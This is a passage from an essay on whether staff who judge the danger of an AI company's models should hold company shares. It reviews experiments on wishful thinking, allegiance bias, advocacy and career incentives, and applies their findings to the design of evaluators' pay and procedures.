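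Thomas's argument about his colleagues' money makes this sum less important but the problem harder to solve. If other employees intend to give billions to causes he supports, a fall in Anthropic's share price hurts those causes whether or not he has pledged anything. An evaluator who was paid entirely in cash but cared about the same causes would have the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to prosper. So might an outside reviewer whose organisation hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff.

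A true altruist would weigh those donations against the harm a dangerous model could do, and the harm would usually be far larger. But charity can make a convenient conclusion feel respectable. An evaluator might be less ashamed to catch herself shading an estimate to protect money for malaria nets or safety research than to protect money for a second home.

This worry has some experimental support. *Self-Serving Altruism?* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2013) reports three experiments in which people could cheat for money. Participants cheated more when others also benefited, and more still as the number of beneficiaries grew. They also seemed to feel less guilty about it. The result needs independent support because other researchers found fabricated data in a different paper that Gino and Ariely co-wrote, which the journal then retracted, and Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed misconduct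 in several other papers, which she denies. Scott Wiltermuth's *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (2011), which involved neither of them, reported a similar pattern in four experiments, even when the person who shared the gains was an anonymous stranger.

These experiments most closely match the situation of the employee who keeps half her shares and pledges the rest, since she and others would both gain. They are less relevant to someone who gives everything away. The participants also knew when they were overstating their results, so the experiments tested dishonest reporting, not sincere mistakes about ambiguous evidence. They cast doubt on whether a pledge removes bias, but they do not show that pledged shares would change what an evaluator believes about a virus test.

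### Where the sides part

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a large shareholding is a conflict of interest. They disagree about what it does to a judge, starting with whether it changes her beliefs. Supporters of paying judges in cash instead of shares think an honest evaluator can come to put the risk at 3% when she should put it at 10%, partly because of her shares. Thomas thinks his own shares have almost no effect on his beliefs. Even if he is right, paying in cash could still be worthwhile, because a judge who sees the danger may soften her report or approve the release to protect her wealth.

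They also need to know whether removing the equity reverses its effect. If it doesn't, Thomas could be right that selling his shares today would not improve his thinking much, even if owning them once affected it.

How much a company could expect to gain from removing equity depends on how strongly other causes bias its judges. The influence of friends, status and years of work would have to be very strong to justify Thomas's ratio of ten to one. Even then, paying judges in cash might be worthwhile if it cost little and did not weaken colleagues' trust in them. Removing the shares could also achieve more than their separate effect suggests if the causes reinforce each other, with a judge believing her colleagues more readily because she profits from agreeing with them.

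If judges without equity were just as optimistic as shareholders when given the same evidence, the case for paying judges in cash instead would look weak. If they were more worried, supporters of cash would still have to show that the shares caused the difference, because people who turn down equity in an AI company may have been more worried to begin with.

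## Whether money changes beliefs, and whether removing it changes them back

A judge's estimate of danger does not show how much of her optimism comes from her shares. The economist Guy Mayraz's model of wishful thinking quantifies this problem, and several experimenters have tested the idea behind it by randomly assigning people financial stakes.

### A payoff that acts like evidence

Wanting something to be true affects a person's belief in the same way as a piece of evidence for it would, Mayraz argues in *Priors and Desires* (2008). His formula, as he wrote it in a later paper, is

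q(s) ∝ p(s) × exp(ψ × f(s))

The symbol s stands for a possible state of the world, such as "this model is dangerous" or "this model is safe". A person would give that state probability p(s) if she had nothing to gain or lose, but she actually gives it probability q(s). Her payoff is f(s) if the state is real. ψ (psi) measures how much her payoffs influence her beliefs. It is positive for an optimist, zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results need scaling to add up to 100%. The impartial belief p(s) need not be correct, but the example below assumes it is.

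With only two states, the formula becomes a sum in log-odds:

believed log-odds of danger = impartial log-odds of danger + ψ × (payoff if dangerous − payoff if safe)

A judge who holds shares makes less money if the model turns out to be dangerous, so for an optimist the last term is negative and lowers her estimate. Only the difference between the two payoffs matters, so fixed pay, which she receives whatever the tests find, cancels out. This is the simplest argument for paying judges in cash.

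Suppose the true risk is 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds. The judge's hopes lower her log-odds by a total of 1.5, to −3.70, so she says 2.4%. The company then replaces her shares with cash. If money caused 1.2 of the 1.5, a distortion of 0.3 remains and she says 7.6%. If money caused only 0.3, a distortion of 1.2 remains and she says 3.2%. These weights are invented, but they show that her original estimate, which was 2.4% in both cases, is little help in predicting how much of her bias cash pay will remove.

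The part unrelated to money could be large, because f(s) covers everything the judge cares about. A dangerous AI could ruin a project she believes in, or kill her and her family. Selling her shares would change none of that, so the model allows plenty of wishful thinking in a judge who owns no shares.

The same distortion also matters less when the evidence is clear. A shift of 1.5 takes a judge from 50% to 18%, but only from 99% to 96%. If Mayraz is right, a company could reduce the influence of shares by running better tests, without changing anyone's pay, though evidence about AI risk is seldom that clear.

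In the model, a person's beliefs depend on the payoffs she faces now. Mayraz gives the example of a picnic that can go ahead only if a sick friend recovers. An optimist who hears that the friend is still ill becomes less confident of sunshine because she no longer has a reason to hope for it, even though the illness has no bearing on the weather. By the same logic, a judge who sold her shares would immediately lose whatever optimism they had caused.

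Mayraz also shows that an optimist's choices can reinforce themselves. Once she decides on the picnic, she becomes more hopeful about the weather, which makes the picnic look like an even better idea. An employee who accepts shares and plans to reconsider later, as Carlsmith does, may find the reasons for giving them up less convincing after owning them.

### Price forecasts, prizes and urns

To test whether people think this way, Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to forecast the price on a later day. He told 73 they were farmers, who would earn more if the price was high, and 72 they were bakers, who would earn more if it was low. Prices ranged from £4,000 to £16,000, and in most sessions students received £1 in real money for each £1,000 of imaginary profit. They could also earn up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the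 session, for an accurate forecast. A forecast could not change the price, so students who wanted the accuracy bonus had reason to give their best guess.

Among the 132 students who said they had always given their best guess, the farmers forecast prices £452 higher on average than the bakers did, with a standard error of £123. Including the 13 others, who admitted afterwards that they had sometimes reported a higher or lower number than they believed, reduces the gap to £390. These results weaken Thomas's argument that his shares barely affect him, because it rests partly on his not noticing any effect.

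The gap was £635 on the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 on the others. It did not shrink when accuracy paid better, but rose from £298 when the largest bonus was £1 to £645 when it was £5, though the increase may well be due to chance. Mayraz varied the bonus to test his model against a rival theory by Brunnermeier and Parker, in which people adopt pleasant beliefs but do so less when mistakes cost them more money. Under that theory, a bonus five times as large should have cut the gap to a fifth. In Mayraz's model the accuracy bonus has no effect, and the average forecast shifts by ψ × κ × σ², where κ is the amount a person earns for each pound on the price and σ² measures their uncertainty.

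Even so, the effect was modest. £452 is less than 4% of the range of possible prices, and it is the gap between two groups with opposite interests. The effect may also not be real. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate it in *Farmers and Bakers* and found apparent pessimism instead.

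Larger prizes did not produce a clearer result. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, asked 326 people at New York University to estimate the chances of four events. Two were particular dice results. The others were whether they had guessed the temperature on a past day to within five degrees, and whether they (or, for some, another participant) had scored in the top 15% on a quiz. For each event, they drew a token from a bag, which gave them an even chance of having $80 at stake if the event had happened. That is a large prize for a laboratory experiment, where participants took home about $25 on average.

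The participants' initial estimates averaged 36%, although the events happened only about 15% of the time. The estimates were too high for all four events and differed only slightly between people with something at stake and people without, so the overestimates are not clear evidence of wishful thinking. Coutts (2019) studied the initial estimates separately in *Testing models of belief bias*. Engelmann and colleagues report that he found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and that higher rewards for accuracy did not reduce it.

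After giving an initial estimate, each participant received three hints about whether the event had happened, each with a two-thirds chance of being true. Coutts measured how much weight people gave the hints, on a scale where 1 is the weight required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. People with a stake gave a weight of 0.59 to hints that the event had happened, which was good news for those with $80 at stake, and 0.78 to hints that it had not. People without a stake gave weights of 0.58 and 0.81, and the differences between the groups were well within chance. The group with a stake also included people judging their own quiz scores without a prize, so pride made no visible difference either.

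Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, got a similar result from a simpler task. The computer chose one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. Participants knew the starting odds and saw five balls drawn, one at a time, from the chosen urn. Some would receive a larger payment if the computer had chosen a particular urn, a difference of £10 according to Coutts. Barron also measured how far each participant adjusted their answers to insure against a bad result, and corrected for it. People with money at stake gave good and bad news about equal weight, and on average came close to following Bayes' rule.

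Coutts's findings on the hints are less damaging to Mayraz's model than they seem. In the model, a payoff shifts a person's whole belief by a fixed amount, and she then responds to new evidence normally. The effect of money should therefore appear in the initial estimates, where Coutts found it only sometimes.

Both experimenters also told people exactly how reliable each piece of evidence was. A blue ball from Barron's urns, for example, should move someone from 50% to 62.5%. The evaluator in the virus example has no such figure, so she has to decide for herself how much a successful run counts. Supporters of cash pay expect bias to enter through that decision. The two experiments are good evidence that money does not make people discount bad news of known reliability, but much weaker evidence about cases where people must judge the reliability themselves.

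A stake may also change what people do more than what they think. Engelmann and colleagues cite Krizan and Windschitl's review of many experiments, which found that people tended to predict the outcomes they wanted but did not give those outcomes higher probabilities. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, likewise describes the earlier evidence for wishful beliefs as weak and the evidence for wishful betting as strong. In his two laboratory market experiments, people who bet on what they hoped for appeared to know more than they did, which made other traders more optimistic. Similarly, an evaluator at an AI company who owns no shares may see her colleagues keeping theirs and take this as a sign that they know the next model is safe.

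(Another theory has fared worse. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that having a stake excites people, who then mistake their excitement for a sign that the outcome is likely. This could make feared outcomes seem likelier as well as hoped-for ones. De Molière and Harris could not replicate the effect in 2016.)

### Fear of losing money

Mayraz, Coutts and Barron all gave people a chance to gain money. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that people deceive themselves more readily about losses, and tested this in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the simplest version, participants saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in the direction linked to a threat, they had a one-in-three chance of getting a mild electric shock or losing some money a few seconds later. Their answer didn't affect the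 threat, but a correct one could earn a bonus.

Someone trying to feel safer would see the harmless tilt too often, and so would make more mistakes on threatening patterns. Participants in the first four experiments did this, recognising an average of 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. The gap was about 4 percentage points with electric shocks and about 17 in the first experiment with money. It was also larger for patterns that were harder to see. Most participants understood that their answers could not prevent a loss, and they were about as biased as the rest.

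The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group of 300 people started with £16 and lost 50p each time a certain pattern appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50p each time. Both groups could expect to finish with about £8. The people facing losses were about 14 points worse at recognising the pattern that cost them money. The bias reversed in the group that could gain, who were about 5 points better at recognising the pattern that paid nothing. They may have been insuring themselves, since correctly saying "no gain" still gave them a chance of the accuracy bonus. The reversal was smaller, and not statistically significant, among people who described themselves as risk-seeking.

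This may explain why the earlier experiments found so little, and it could matter for how pay is designed. What follows is inference, because none of these experiments involved company shares. An employee who owns shares can look up their value, and a fall in the price takes away something she has. An option that might be worth a fortune is more like a possible gain. Unvested shares could be either, depending on whether she already thinks of them as hers. If she has agreed to buy a house with next year's shares, she will probably experience their cancellation as a loss.

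If people distort their beliefs mainly to avoid thinking about losses, the shares a judge already owns are more dangerous than the gains she could still make from equity. Vesting could even increase her bias without changing the amount of money at stake, because she would now own shares she had only hoped to receive. A company that stopped granting new shares but let judges keep their old ones would then be removing the less harmful part. A judge paid in cash could have the same bias, however, because she can still lose her job and the salary she depends on.

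Having something to lose seemed to matter more than how much. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, people reported feeling more anxious, but the bias rose by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. If this held for larger sums, reducing a judge's holding from $6 million to $1 million would do very little, and the threat to her salary might be enough to keep her optimistic. But comparing 10p with £5 is a poor guide to how millions of dollars affect people. Mayraz's model is no better a guide if payoffs are measured in plain dollars, because the distortion is proportional to the payoff. A value of ψ large enough to matter for a few pounds would make anyone with a million at stake virtually certain of whatever suited them.

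In the first experiment with money, where a correct answer could earn £8, people were right 71.2% of the time when no loss was possible and 60.3% of the time when the pattern was one that could cost them money. That is a drop of about 0.5 in log-odds. A distortion of this size would lower the estimate of the judge who should say 10% to about 6%. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because identifying a striped patch is different from estimating a danger, and Engelmann and colleagues warn against using their figures to predict effects elsewhere. Still, the result does not support a weight as large as the 1.2 in the worked example, unless much larger stakes have much larger effects.

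Some companies might prefer to let judges keep their shares and reward them for accuracy. The experiments suggest that this would usually fail. In the first experiment with money, the bias was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10p and 17.0 points when it could earn £8, although people took longer to answer and said they concentrated more for the larger reward. Engelmann and colleagues also cite work by Simmons and Massey in which rewards of up to $50 did not stop football fans from overrating their own team.

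Rewards did reduce bias for some people in an experiment where extra effort produced better evidence. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, long enough to count many of them. Among people who sometimes counted, the bias was smaller when the bonus was larger. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time, and their remaining bias was too small to distinguish from chance. A risk judge can seldom settle a question by counting, but she may be able to run a test 50 times instead of five. Paying for the extra runs would probably do more good than paying a bonus for accuracy, which the company could not calculate until it knew whether she had been right.

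The bias also varied a good deal between people. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the opposite bias. Those who were more biased in one half of an experiment tended to be more biased in the other half too (a correlation of about 0.5). Thomas could therefore be right that his shares have little effect on him, while a colleague with the same contract regularly deceives herself.

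### After the bonus ends

Apart from the rewards for accuracy, people's payoffs in all these experiments depended on what was true, whereas a risk judge's payoff depends largely on what she says. A warning can lower the share price even if it is mistaken, and a danger she never mentions may not lower it until long after she has sold her shares. Her position is more like that of a financial adviser who earns a commission.

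*Persistent bias in advice-giving* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) tested what happens when an adviser's incentive is removed. Participants playing advisers had to recommend one of three gambles to a less informed client. Gamble A was so risky that only someone who enjoyed risk should have wanted it. Some advisers received a small bonus for recommending it. All the advisers then chose a gamble for themselves and finally advised a second client, with no bonus for either.

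While the bonus was on offer, more than half the advisers recommended A, compared with almost none in the group without it. When the advisers chose for themselves, slightly under 10% of the group without the bonus took A, and those who had been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to take it. This suggests that the money changed what some advisers thought, as well as what they said. With the second client, 30% of the advisers who had been offered the bonus still recommended A, compared with almost none of the others. On these rounded figures, about half of the bonus's effect on recommendations remained after the bonus was removed.

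Chen and Gesche's explanation is that people don't like to think of themselves as corruptible. An adviser who recommended A for money, and then recommends something safer as soon as the money stops, more or less admits that the money was her reason. If she instead persuades herself that A is a good gamble, she can repeat her advice with a clear conscience. In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche warn that rules banning commissions may therefore take considerable time to work on advisers who have earned them for years.

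This contradicts the simplest reading of Mayraz's model, in which the bias disappears along with the payoff. But the model can fit this finding if the payoff includes a person's opinion of herself. Taking the bonus gives the adviser a new reason to want A to be a good choice, and that reason remains when the bonus ends. An evaluator's past approvals could have the same effect after she sells her shares.

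Suppose, in the earlier example, that half of the distortion due to money remains after the judge gives up her shares. The true risk is still 10%, and the total distortion while she holds shares is still 1.5.

| Judge's position | Estimate if money supplied 1.2 of the 1.5 | Estimate if money supplied 0.3 of the 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Held shares, now paid in cash | 4.3% | 2.8% |
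| Never held shares | 7.6% | 3.2% |

If money was the main cause of the judge's optimism, switching her to cash would still leave her estimate at less than half the true risk, while a judge who had never held shares would come much closer. If money was a minor cause, the company would gain little from switching her to cash or from using a judge who had never held shares. The figure of one half is only an illustration, because it comes from an experiment in which people chose between gambles for a few minutes.

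### Learning about the money before or after judging

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, looked at when the bias sets in. Advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission that depended on which one they chose. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only after they had evaluated them privately. By the time they made a recommendation, both groups knew the same facts and faced the same temptation. RIA Intel, a news outlet for investment advisers, reported more than 2,000 participants.

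Advisers who knew about the commission from the start were more likely to give biased advice. Knowing about it early also affected what they believed about the investments and which one they preferred. An adviser who has already concluded that one investment is better has to go against her own opinion to earn the commission on the other. If she knows about the commission first, she can convince herself that the investment that pays it is better and then recommend that investment sincerely. Gneezy and colleagues found that biased advice continued when advisers had even a minimal justification for it, but went away when every justification was removed.

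This fits the view of supporters of cash pay that money can sway honest people only when there is some ambiguity. It also suggests that money biases a judge while she is weighing the evidence, so losing her shares afterward will not necessarily make her weigh it again. An evaluator who decided last month that the successful virus runs were flukes will probably still remember them that way.

In a Carnegie Mellon University account of the research, Saccardo suggested delaying information about commissions and leaving advisers less room for interpretation. A company cannot hide a judge's own shares from her, but it could hide which grades could affect their value. It could mix transcripts from its new model with those from older and competing models, and have her record her grades before she learns which are which. The company could also decide before testing which results would count as dangerous,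 though it would have to be strict, since even a thin excuse was enough for the advisers.

### Never granting shares or taking them away

Both experiments on advisers suggest that it is better never to grant shares to risk judges than to withdraw them later, and Moore and colleagues' account of auditors would suggest the same. A judge who has never held shares can form her first opinion of a model without that stake. If a long-serving judge gives up her shares and then judges the next model more harshly, she and her colleagues may ask what changed, and the easiest way for her to avoid that question is to keep judging as before.

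The results on losses are another reason not to grant shares in the first place. If owning something is what makes people afraid to lose it, a judge who has never owned shares may also be less tempted to explain away a warning sign. She would still need some protection for her salary, and she might still be too optimistic, since agents on a flat fee can stay biased too. But she would not hold equity, which is the easiest stake for the company to do without.

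Existing judges are harder to debias. Buying out their shares is probably still worthwhile, because the advisers' bias fell by about half when the bonus ended. The buyout could reduce bias more if the company also gave these judges new kinds of models to assess and asked someone else to review the models they had already approved. The company could also have them start each assessment from the raw test results instead of last year's report. Neither step would require anyone to admit they had been biased, which matters if Chen and Gesche are right about why people stick to their old advice.

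These conclusions come from experiments that paid small bonuses to students and online volunteers. Chen and Gesche's advisers earned their bonus once and gave their next advice soon afterwards, whereas a judge at Anthropic may hold shares for years before giving them up. Her bias might fade over several years of cash pay, or it might be harder to change because she had held it for so long. Research on bank loan officers is closer to real working conditions. Until someone studies risk judges through such a change, a company that switches to cash should expect more improvement from new judges than from its current ones, who know its models best.

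## Bias in judges with no financial stake

Suppose an AI company hires a risk judge who has never owned its shares and pays her entirely in cash. She still works for the company whose model she is judging, has a self-image to protect, hopes for promotion, and has colleagues who mostly own shares. Any of these could make her too optimistic. Promotion would also bring her money, but removing equity from her pay doesn't remove that financial stake.

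### Working for one side

Experimenters can separate the effect of a role from the effect of pay by giving people the same role and paying them differently. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, did this with 112 people in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent to advise each. All four read the same background report on a company, E-Settle. The buyer and the seller each publicly stated a value for it, and their agents either endorsed that figure or suggested another. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

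Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3. Agents therefore gained nothing by favouring their clients in private, and could lose the bonus. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

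Some agents earned a flat $9. Others earned $3 plus 50 cents for each million dollars by which the price moved in their client's favour. The rest earned $3, and after the negotiation their client could award them up to $10 in future business. How agents were paid did not significantly affect the private valuations. Agents on a flat fee sided with their clients despite having no financial reason to. In Mayraz's model, a flat fee has no effect on bias because it is the same in every outcome, so their bias had to come from something else they wanted, such as success for the client.

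This is direct evidence that bias can survive without a financial stake, but it does not show that pay has no effect. There were only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of side and pay, and their valuations varied widely, with a standard deviation of about $6.4 million within each side. The difference between the gaps in two pay groups has a standard error of about $4.2 million (6.4 × √(4/9.3)). For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which here is nearly $12 million. The gap between sellers' and buyers' agents was only $7.8 million, so if a flat fee had cut the bias in half, the experiment would probably have missed it. The experiment's stakes were also tiny compared with $6 million in shares.

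Moore and colleagues then ran a similar experiment in which every agent earned a flat $9. Sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. The $5.2 million gap was two-thirds the size of the earlier one, but the decrease could easily be chance, and some agents in the earlier experiment had also earned a flat fee. Suppose a judge paid in cash also kept two-thirds of her bias. In the earlier example, where the true risk is 10% and the judge's total distortion is 1.5 in log-odds, her estimate would rise only from 2.4% to 3.9%.

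The flat-fee experiment also tested whether a closer relationship increases bias. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and some also chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. These differences had no significant effect. Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but that gap could also be chance. The experiment is a weak test of Thomas's claim that friends distort judgment far more than shares do, because a few minutes of conversation is too short to form a friendship.

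The agents knew that their roles had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the experiment that varied pay, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private valuations by about $0.9 million, but those valuations were $3.6 million above the professors' figure. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. A judge who corrected for her bias by a similar underestimate would leave most of it in place.

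Moore and colleagues offer two explanations. People who have just argued for a high price remember the arguments for a high price most easily. People also adjust their beliefs to match what they have said in public, to avoid feeling like hypocrites. Money might weaken this second effect, because people who can tell themselves they did it for the fee have less need to believe what they said. If so, some judges paid in cash could end up more sincerely convinced by their own reassurances. But Chen and Gesche found that advisers stuck to their advice after a bonus ended, which suggests otherwise. Those advisers could have attributed their advice to the bonus, yet they still seem to have persuaded themselves.

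Pay did affect what the agents told their clients. About half of the other agents endorsed the client's figure outright, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did, and most of the changes they suggested would have made the figure even more favourable to the client. Moore and colleagues conclude that money influenced public reports more than private beliefs. If the same holds for risk judges, paying them in cash would do more to stop them slanting their reports than to correct estimates they sincerely hold.

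The agents in these experiments were openly on the client's side, but a company asks a risk judge to be impartial, so auditors are a closer comparison. In another experiment, Moore and colleagues gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them and half to imagine that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors 21%. This effect is smaller than the one on agents, but it came from only a sentence or two about an imaginary client.

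Some of the auditors worked out their own figures before they saw the company's. This made no detectable difference, although the theory of moral seduction implies that it should have made them more independent. A company that asks its judges to form their own estimates before reading the draft safety report may therefore gain less than the theory suggests.

### Experts for the prosecution and the defence

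Some US states can keep a sex offender locked up after his sentence ends if a court finds him too dangerous to release. Psychologists estimate the danger, often for one side in the case. Their work is closer to an AI risk judge's than valuing a company is, because they use incomplete evidence to score how likely something terrible is.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists for an allegiance effect, a shift in a judge's assessment towards the side the judge works for. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts believed they were doing real consulting work at $100 a file. A retired lawyer talked to each for 15 minutes, posing as a prosecutor to half and as a defence lawyer to the rest. All the experts then scored the same case files.

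Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on a 40-point checklist for psychopathy than those who thought they were working for the defence. Pacific Standard reports that when the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, at which a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if there were no effect.

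The effect was weaker on a second test, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. An AI company could therefore write stricter rules for grading its own tests.

The experts resembled judges paid in cash in that their fee did not depend on their scores, but the lawyer also hinted at future paid work, according to the researchers' project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. An expert who wanted that work had a financial reason to please him. The experiment is good evidence that honest professionals lean towards whoever hires them, but it cannot separate loyalty from the hope of more paid work. It also had no experts working for a neutral party, so the results do not show which side's scores were further from the truth.

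A newer German experiment included a neutral party, the court, and did not offer participants future work. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant first read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and later rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged about 20 among participants working for the defence, 27 among those working for the victim's lawyer and 28 among those working for the court. These differences fell just short of statistical significance. However, participants working for the defence gave more attention to evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer.

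Otzipka and Volbert also had about half the participants compare the rival explanations in a structured table, which made no significant difference to either measure. They point out that earlier researchers who used similar letters had mixed success in producing allegiance, so it is evidently not automatic. Murrie's larger effect may be partly due to the lawyer's hint about future work, and perhaps also to his experts' belief that the cases were real.

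### Arguing for a conclusion

In ten experiments with 3,104 people, psychologists found that paying someone to argue for a position changed what they believed about other people's character, their guilt and the punishment they deserved. This happened even when participants could earn money for accurate beliefs. It also happened to practising lawyers, although law schools teach that a lawyer can argue for a client and still judge the case objectively. These experiments, too, don't separate the effect of the role from the effect of money, because participants had a financial reason to argue well.

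Law students have shown the same bias without a client or a fee. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a class exercise in which 391 students held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. He randomly assigned them to argue for the government, argue against it or play a judge, and then asked them in an anonymous survey which side would win. Of the students who had argued for the government, 50% said it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of those who had played judges.

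In two of the six semesters, a randomly chosen half of the class also read a reminder to answer as a neutral observer. Among those who read it, the two sides' predictions still differed by 26 percentage points, compared with 31 among students who prepared the same way without the reminder. The difference may be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. Spamann also notes that a gap of 30 points could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased. His results, like those of the experiments on money, are consistent with some judges being largely immune to bias.

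A risk judge acts as an advocate when she helps explain to regulators, customers or the public why a model is safe. If arguing for a conclusion makes people believe it, a company should have someone other than its risk judges explain why its models are safe. It could also have an evaluator argue that a model is dangerous, which would probably bias her towards caution and give executives two opposing cases to compare.

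A company could also try two simpler remedies within a week, without changing anyone's contract. Spamann cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants in a legal dispute wrote down the weaknesses of their own case, and the bias disappeared. It also disappeared in an experiment by Schweizer, in which people estimated each ingredient of a probability calculation separately and then saw the result. But neither experiment used lawyers, and Otzipka and Volbert's structured table failed, so there is reason not to expect too much of either method.

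### Identity

Some people join an AI company because they believe it is more responsible than its competitors. If such a person finds that its new model is dangerous, she may have to ask whether she was wrong about the company, and perhaps wrong to spend several years working there. Paying her in cash instead of equity would not make that question less painful.

None of the experiments above tests identity directly, because people don't build an identity around a role they have just been assigned. The closest evidence in this literature is research, cited by Spamann, in which law clerks and students judged legal arguments partly according to their own political views. People hold political views longer and more deeply than a classroom role, and usually earn nothing from them.

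A judge who sees herself as objective can also overlook her own bias. Murrie's team sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) calls this a "blind spot". Giving up shares might make it larger, since a judge with no equity has visible proof of her independence and may feel less need to question her own reasoning. This is speculation, but a company could guard against it with little extra effort by having someone else check her work as closely as before.

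Identity can bias a judge towards pessimism as well as optimism. An evaluator who sees herself as someone who catches dangers others miss has a reason to find some, just as a researcher may favour a therapy she helped to develop. Two judges with the same salary could therefore lean in opposite directions. The risk to the company is greatest when nearly all its judges see themselves the same way.

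### Career

If a judge has no equity, the formula for what she can expect to lose by giving a warning still includes her job and future pay. Research on stock analysts gives some idea of how employers might reward optimism with better careers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts who forecast companies' earnings for some 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. The firms made money when clients bought shares and when companies hired them to sell new shares, and optimistic forecasts helped with both.

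Hong and Kubik measured how often each analyst's forecasts over three years exceeded the average forecast of other analysts covering the same companies. Among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic were 90% more likely to move up to a prestigious firm and 38% less likely to move down from one. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at less prestigious firms moved up in a typical year, so the most optimistic had a chance of roughly 5%.

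Employers also rewarded accuracy. The least accurate tenth of analysts were about 62% more likely to move down. But accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers, and optimism mattered more, when they covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell. Employers seem to have cared least about accuracy for these companies, where they had the most to gain from optimistic forecasts.

Career incentives may bias risk judges more than they bias financial analysts. An employer that wants accuracy can compare an analyst's forecast with a company's actual earnings within months and reward the analyst accordingly. Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk that quickly. But a manager deciding on a promotion can see that a judge delayed a launch, and may hold it against them.

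The optimistic analysts in Hong and Kubik's study may have had other qualities that employers liked, such as a talent for selling, so optimism may not have caused all the promotions. Hong and Kubik also observed only what analysts published, which may have differed from what they believed. If the analysts' reports were too optimistic but their beliefs were not, an AI company could counter the same bias by letting its judges submit their estimates anonymously.

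Outside reviewers have career motives too. Horton, Serafeim and Wu found in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* that analysts who cover banks made relatively optimistic first forecasts of the year for banks that might later employ them, but not for other banks. The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement that separated analysts from investment bankers at large US firms. A reviewer at a small testing group who hopes to work at Anthropic is in much the same position, and a ban on owning Anthropic's shares would not change that.

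Reviewers also depend on companies for access. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied analysts who published optimistic early forecasts and then cut them just before the results, which made it easier for managers to beat expectations. These analysts made more accurate forecasts and were less likely to lose their jobs. Ke and Yu's explanation is that managers rewarded them with better information. A group that tests AI models may similarly fear losing early access to the next model if it writes a harsh report, and it can't do its work without access.

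Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. A junior AI risk evaluator who puts the danger at 10% when everyone else says 3% could similarly hurt their career, even if they are right.

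### Colleagues and shared denial

Fear of standing out can explain why that evaluator reports 3% while believing 10%. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, offers an explanation of how she might come to believe 3%. In his model, thinking about the future makes people feel hope or dread now, and they have some power to ignore or forget bad news. Ignoring it spares them the dread but leads them to make worse decisions. A simplified version of the choice is that a person denies bad news if

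s × L > M

where L is the loss she would expect if she faced the truth, s is how much dread she feels for each unit of that loss, and M is the cost of the mistakes she will make if she denies it.

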